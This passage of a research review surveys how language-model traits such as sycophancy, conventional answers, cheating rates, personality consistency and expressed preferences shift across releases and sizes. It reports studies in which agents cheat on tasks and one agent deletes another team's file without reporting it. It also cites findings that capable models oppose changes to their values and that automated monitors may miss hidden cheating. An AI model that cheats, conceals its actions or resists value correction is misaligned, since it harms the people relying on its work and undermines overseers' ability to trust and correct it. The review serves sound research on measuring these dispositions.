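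The models' tendency to agree with users changed by at most .06 in any of the three families. This is weak evidence of stable deference, because ordinary prompts seldom give a model a reason to disagree. A test that applies pressure could show a much larger change.

Averaging over traits can also hide a large change in one of them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used language models to rate how well 49 models supported people in distress. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average of nine traits fell by only 0.32 on a 10-point scale. One trait, knowing when not to give advice, fell by 2.44, about 85% of the total decline. GPT-5 no longer held back advice by default, but it still could when instructed. Telling it to listen without trying to solve the problem raised its score on this trait by 3.46, above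 GPT-4.1's usual level.

### How conventional the answers are

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured a subtler disposition, the tendency to give the same answer as every other model. The census asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", with one word allowed, and asked each question eight times. About 95% of the answers to that question were "oak". The score for an answer a is its surprisal,

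s(a) = −log₂[(count of a among other models + 1) / (number of other models' answers + V)]

where V is the number of distinct answers, and the added terms keep the score finite when nobody else gave the answer. An answer that makes up half of the others' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores about 3. A model's score is its average over all questions, so a low score means conventional answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

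Parikh also measured how much these answers vary when the release stays the same. Of the 44 models first tested in July 2026, 41 were still available in the autumn. On the 31 questions asked both times, their pooled answers had moved by .031 bits per question on a standard measure of difference between distributions, close to the .028 between two random halves of the same data. The pooled answers had therefore barely changed in about three months, which makes the differences between releases easier to trust.

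Parikh's data don't clearly show that newer releases give more conventional answers. Across 58 models from six families, the correlation between release order and surprisal within families was −.27, but the newer releases also included more small, fast models. When Parikh separated these from the flagship models, the correlation weakened to −.12, which chance could explain.

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over successive releases. Claude did too up to Opus 4.5, then partly reversed. Among the newer Claude models, Sonnet 5 (1.19) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed close to the conventional end, while Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) scored higher.

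The tendency to cheat and the tendency to give conventional answers don't change together consistently. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, cheating fell from 97% to 0% and the answers became more conventional, with the score falling from 1.94 to 1.24 bits. From Claude Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, cheating also almost disappeared, but the answers became less conventional.

Models in the same family can still share preferences for particular words even when their overall scores differ. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers belonged to the same family. Parikh's simulation, which accounted for how often each model gives unusual answers and how rare those answers are, predicted about 43.

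### Cheating in the newest releases

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios, which offers a check on the cheating results with different tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

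Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Ozer and colleagues found a similar contrast between Gemini 3.8 Flash (67%) and another Gemini 4 model, Argon (13%). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 and places open models from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, among the worst. This broad agreement makes it less likely that newer models have low rates only on the simple programming tasks.

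Small differences on the tracker mean much less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to 4 percentage points to the average, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could therefore come from a single scenario, unlike the gap between the two Gemini models.

The method of detecting cheating can also distort comparisons between releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* relies on an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it presents its rates as lower bounds. If a newer release hid its cheating better, such a monitor could record a fall in cheating that had not happened. Ozer and colleagues avoid this problem within their narrow task by using a rule that checks what the finished code does.

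### What changes along with the name

None of these comparisons can show why a release differs from its predecessor. Even when two generations in Fan and colleagues' study were the same size, the developer could have changed the training data, architecture, message format or post-training. Kimi's steady rate of cheating is just as hard to explain, because Moonshot may have passed the tendency on from model to model, or similar training may have produced it separately each time.

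Researchers can test only the models that developers chose to publish and that are still available. A model family could therefore look stable because its developer discarded the versions that had changed most.

Default settings can make releases differ without any change in the weights. In Parikh's census, 25 models could answer with or without reasoning first. With their normal settings, 22 of them gave more conventional answers than with reasoning turned off, and the average score was 1.54 bits instead of 2.10. If a company turned reasoning on by default in its next release, the model would appear to have become more conventional.

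Different models may share the same name. Around the release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Meta had a separate, experimental version on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions on the same prompts. The experimental version was more verbose than the public one in nearly every pair (a strength of .97) and more enthusiastic almost as often (.95). People who chose Maverick for its Arena ranking therefore got a model with a very different manner from the one users had voted on.

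DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 releases provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison because, according to Parikh, they descend from the same base model, so their differences must come from later training. V3.2 gave much less conventional answers, at 3.23 bits compared with 1.61. Most of that gap arose because V3.2's answers varied more when a question was repeated. The gap shrank to 2.03 against 1.48 when Parikh requested each model's most probable answer. In the cheating study, V3-0324 cheated in 32% of episodes and V3.2 in 88%. Sharing a base model therefore did not keep either disposition stable. DeepSeek had both continued training the base and adopted a new reinforcement-learning method, and separating the effects of these two changes would require testing the checkpoints in between.

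## What changes with model size

DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, so size can't explain the differences between them. In most other comparisons between releases, size may have changed along with other things. The effect of size alone matters because researchers often study small models, which are cheaper to train and test, and hope the results also hold for large ones.

Larger models might answer more consistently than small ones, or show particular traits more or less strongly. Whether a small model's profile predicts that of a larger model trained the same way is a separate question. For example, sycophancy could fall steadily with size even if we couldn't predict which questions sway a large model from those that sway a small one.

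### Whether larger models answer more consistently

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion weights and collected over two million responses. Its method, PERSIST, combines a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with a 27-item one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model rates one statement at a time from 1 to 5, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. It repeats the questionnaire 250 times, with the statements in a different random order each time. Except in the reasoning experiment, the temperature is zero, so almost all the variation comes from changes to the prompt.

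Larger models gave steadier answers, but even above 400 billion weights, the standard deviation of an answer across runs was more than 0.3 points. A model that answered 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the roughly nine items for each Big Five trait varied independently, the trait score would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 / √9, or 0.1 points. It would vary more if some question orders pushed all nine answers in the same direction.

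Part of the improvement may come from the limits of the scale. Larger models gave more extreme answers, and an answer with an average of μ on a 1-to-5 scale can have a standard deviation of at most

√[(μ − 1)(5 − μ)]

On a 1-to-5 scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 when the average score is 3, but no higher than 0.87 when the average is 4.8. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that such ceiling effects may have reduced the variation without making the models' behaviour more stable.

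The effects of the other changes also depended on size:

- **Paraphrase.** The researchers used 100 rewordings of each question. In models with at least 50 billion weights, rewording caused more variation than reordering did. Smaller models showed no clear difference.
- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made models below 50 billion weights much less consistent and larger ones more consistent.
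- **Reasoning.** Answers usually varied more when models reasoned first, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss models they varied more as reasoning effort increased.

Only four models in the size comparisons had at least 50 billion weights, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B, had more than 400 billion. With four models, a signed-rank test that treats each model as one data point can't produce a two-sided p-value below .125. The reported p-values, below .01 for paraphrase and below .001 for history, must therefore come from tests that treat individual questions as data points. They are good evidence about those four models but not about large models in general.

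With reasoning, many models became more confident in their answers even though those answers became less consistent. For example, a model might assign about half the probability to 4 and half to 5 without reasoning. With reasoning, it might answer 4 with high confidence in one run and 5 with high confidence in the next. A model's confidence in a single answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it would give that answer again.

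Rewriting the human questionnaires to suit language models did not reduce the variation. Assigning roles had mixed effects. Models answered more consistently as a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, and less consistently as a character with schizophrenia.

The 2024 version of this work, *LLMs and Personalities*, linked size to consistency more strongly than the later results do. It found larger models more consistent for most personas, although the pattern varied by trait. It also reported that conversation history increased variation, but the later results suggest that this mainly applies to smaller models.

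### Whether traits rise or fall with size

In PERSIST, larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, manipulative, narcissistic and callous. Some of this pattern could arise because larger models have less response bias, though Meyer and colleagues found that bias falls only weakly with size. The self-descriptions may also be a poor guide to behaviour, as Jung and colleagues found for racism.

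Researchers have compared models of different sizes on sycophancy more often than on any other behaviour. In 2022, Perez and colleagues generated behavioural tests automatically and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), this early work identified sycophancy as a behaviour that can worsen with scale.

Recent studies of factual questions mostly find the opposite. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 questions, with and without a user's suggested answer. They separated several ways of responding to the suggestion:

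| The model's answer alone | The user's suggestion | The model's new answer | How often this happens as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Less often |
| Wrong | Right | Right | More often in most families |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | No consistent trend |

Larger models were better at keeping a correct answer under pressure, but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. Average accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points, when the user presented the wrong answer as a shared belief ("We think the answer is...").

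A model may change its answers less often because they start with a larger lead over the alternatives, rather than because it defers less. Yao and colleagues showed this for training stages. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured the lead and how much pressure changed it in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights. Among base models, larger ones had larger leads but were slightly more sensitive to pressure. Among instruction-tuned models, leads grew faster with size, and larger models were less sensitive to pressure.

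The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size. It sometimes made small models more likely to give in, but usually made large ones less likely to. Testing a training method only on a small model could therefore mislead a researcher about its effect on a large one. De Marez and colleagues tested each tuned model in its own chat format, which may explain part of the difference from base models.

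Size is far from the only influence. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) scored five Qwen models on resistance to sycophancy:

| Qwen generation | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7B | 13.72 | 14B | 19.34 |
| 3 | 4B | 13.09 | | |
| 3.5 | 2B | 2.59 | 4B | 6.42 |

Doubling the size raised the score by 5.6 points in one generation and 3.8 in another, but the two 4-billion-weight models, from different generations, differed by 6.7 points. *SyPS* (2026) similarly found large differences in sensitivity to social cues among models with 7 to 14 billion weights, although the largest model it tested, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive. Across 13 models, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and how much an agreeable persona increased sycophancy.

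Question difficulty can also reverse the trend. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 followed none. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed 24% to 32% of wrong hints. The paper attributes this to GPT-3.5 lacking the skill to justify a wrong answer to a hard problem. The comparison shows how ability can affect a sycophancy score, but it can't isolate the effect of size because the models were released years apart.

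### Whether preferences become more coherent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied a broader part of character, the preferences a model expresses between possible states of the world. They asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. The probability of choosing x over y is

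P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1 and y of 0, and their standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts most of its choices. Preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak is an incoherent cycle. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. More capable models' utilities also predicted their choices better and were more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from overlapping pretraining data.

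More capable models also placed less value on gaining power through force, but were more opposed to future changes in their own values. The models expressed these preferences by choosing between written descriptions, and the researchers note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

Unreliable measurement could explain part of the convergence. Noise lowers the correlation between two models' utilities, so larger models could appear more alike simply because their choices were less noisy.

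*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of coherence with choices that had consequences. Each of 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the chosen one. For ordinary user questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (r = −.67). Excluding the six models that most strongly favoured option A or option B changed the correlation only to −.60. For professional tasks, however, a similar exclusion left a correlation of −.25, which chance could easily explain.

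The two teams interpret these position effects differently. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always choosing A, the first option, can express indifference. GPT-4o chose A whether the car or the $3,000 came first, but consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Wang and colleagues reply that cyclical choices are incoherent whatever causes them. The cause matters for measuring character, because a smaller position bias changes how a model answers rather than what it prefers.

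A model no longer needs to be very large to have coherent preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of Qwen3.5-9B's held-out choices, compared with an average of 94.4% across seven models.

Even a coherent ranking may depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that translation, changes in punctuation and unrelated software logs hardly affected the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Trhlik and colleagues changed what the model was writing and found larger effects. The table shows three of their five models. An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. The last column gives the highest rate across the five conditions divided by the lowest.

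| | Significant changes in country choices, of 60 tests | Average change in an outcome's rank, of 50 places | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 2.7 | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 1.5 | 2.15 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 2.6 | 3.68 times |

Sensitivity to context increases with capability when measured by the number of significant changes. But outcomes moved further in the smaller Llama's ranking than in the larger one's. A significance test detects a shift more easily when the model otherwise answers consistently, so the first column may partly measure consistency. The exchange rates, which don't depend on significance, do support greater sensitivity in the more capable models. Across all five models, the median change in exchange rate was a factor of 2.47, so a claim that a model values one life as much as a given number of others needs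 to state the context.

### Whether a small model's profile predicts a larger one's

No study appears to have tested directly whether a small model's profile predicts the profile of a larger model trained the same way. The finding that preferences converge doesn't answer this, because it comes from comparing models from many developers. If most models prefer saving a life to receiving money, a small model's ranking will partly predict any large model's ranking, even if the large model comes from another developer.

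Wang and colleagues found that models agreed fairly well on which kinds of question they preferred to answer, with a median rank correlation of .79, but less well on professional tasks, at about .5 to .6. On those tasks, models' preferences tended to resemble those of models with similar capability. More capable models also showed a greater aversion to tedium, choosing the shorter version more often for repetitive tasks than for creative ones, so a test of a weak model could miss this tendency.

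Parikh gave the one-word census to Olmo models at each stage of training, which is the closest comparison within one model family. Higher scores on the census mean less conventional answers.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |

The small model's results correctly indicate that SFT has the largest effect and makes answers more conventional, but they don't predict the size of that effect. They also don't predict one of the larger model's habits. When asked to pick any word, the larger model chose "serendipity" in 14% of its answers after SFT, while the small one never chose it in 50 attempts. If the small model's true rate were also 14%, the chance of it never choosing the word in 50 attempts would be less than one in a thousand.

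This result covers one habit in one pair of models, and Parikh ran the larger model in a compressed form. Huang and Cai also found similar timing across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they didn't test whether a small model's item map predicts a larger one's.

### Why released models rarely isolate size

Models of different sizes in the same series often come from different releases. In the Llama 3 series used by Seo and colleagues, the models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights are from version 3.2, the 8-billion model is from 3.1 and the 70-billion model is from 3.3, so any trend across them combines the effect of size with differences between versions. Parikh states that size, recency and the intensity of post-training also vary together in the census.

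Many studies don't plot results against model size. Mazeika and colleagues instead used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Wang and colleagues used an index of overall ability. These measures are practical because developers don't publish the size of many proprietary models. But a small recent model can outscore a large old one, so a correlation with ability may reflect better training data rather than size.

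Models released on the same day may differ in training as well as size. A developer can give the larger one more data or more reinforcement learning, or train the smaller one on the larger one's answers. Training on those answers could make the two models' characters similar even if training each model separately would not.

A controlled series would require training models of perhaps 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion weights on the same text in the same order, followed by the same SFT examples and preference pairs. Some differences are unavoidable, because the best learning rate may depend on size and, in reinforcement learning, each model trains on its own answers. Researchers would also have to decide whether to train every model on the same amount of text or train larger ones on more, as is often done in practice. They would learn different things from each design, so ideally a series would include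 both.

Each size would need models trained from several random seeds, to show how closely two models can match when they differ only by seed. Suppose the profiles of two 30-billion-parameter models with different seeds correlate at .60 after subtracting the group's average profile. If a 1-billion-parameter model from the same recipe correlates with them at .45, it shares much of what is repeatable about their character. If it correlates at only .10, and so does a small model from an unrelated recipe, testing it reveals almost nothing distinctive about the larger models.

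One training recipe would be enough to compare the profiles of small and large models, but not to test whether recipes rank in the same order at both sizes. A developer might want to use small models to predict which of several datasets will produce the most cautious large model. Checking whether this works requires training small and large models on every dataset and comparing the rankings. With only four datasets, the rankings could match perfectly by chance, so a convincing test would need many more, and training the large models would account for most of the cost.
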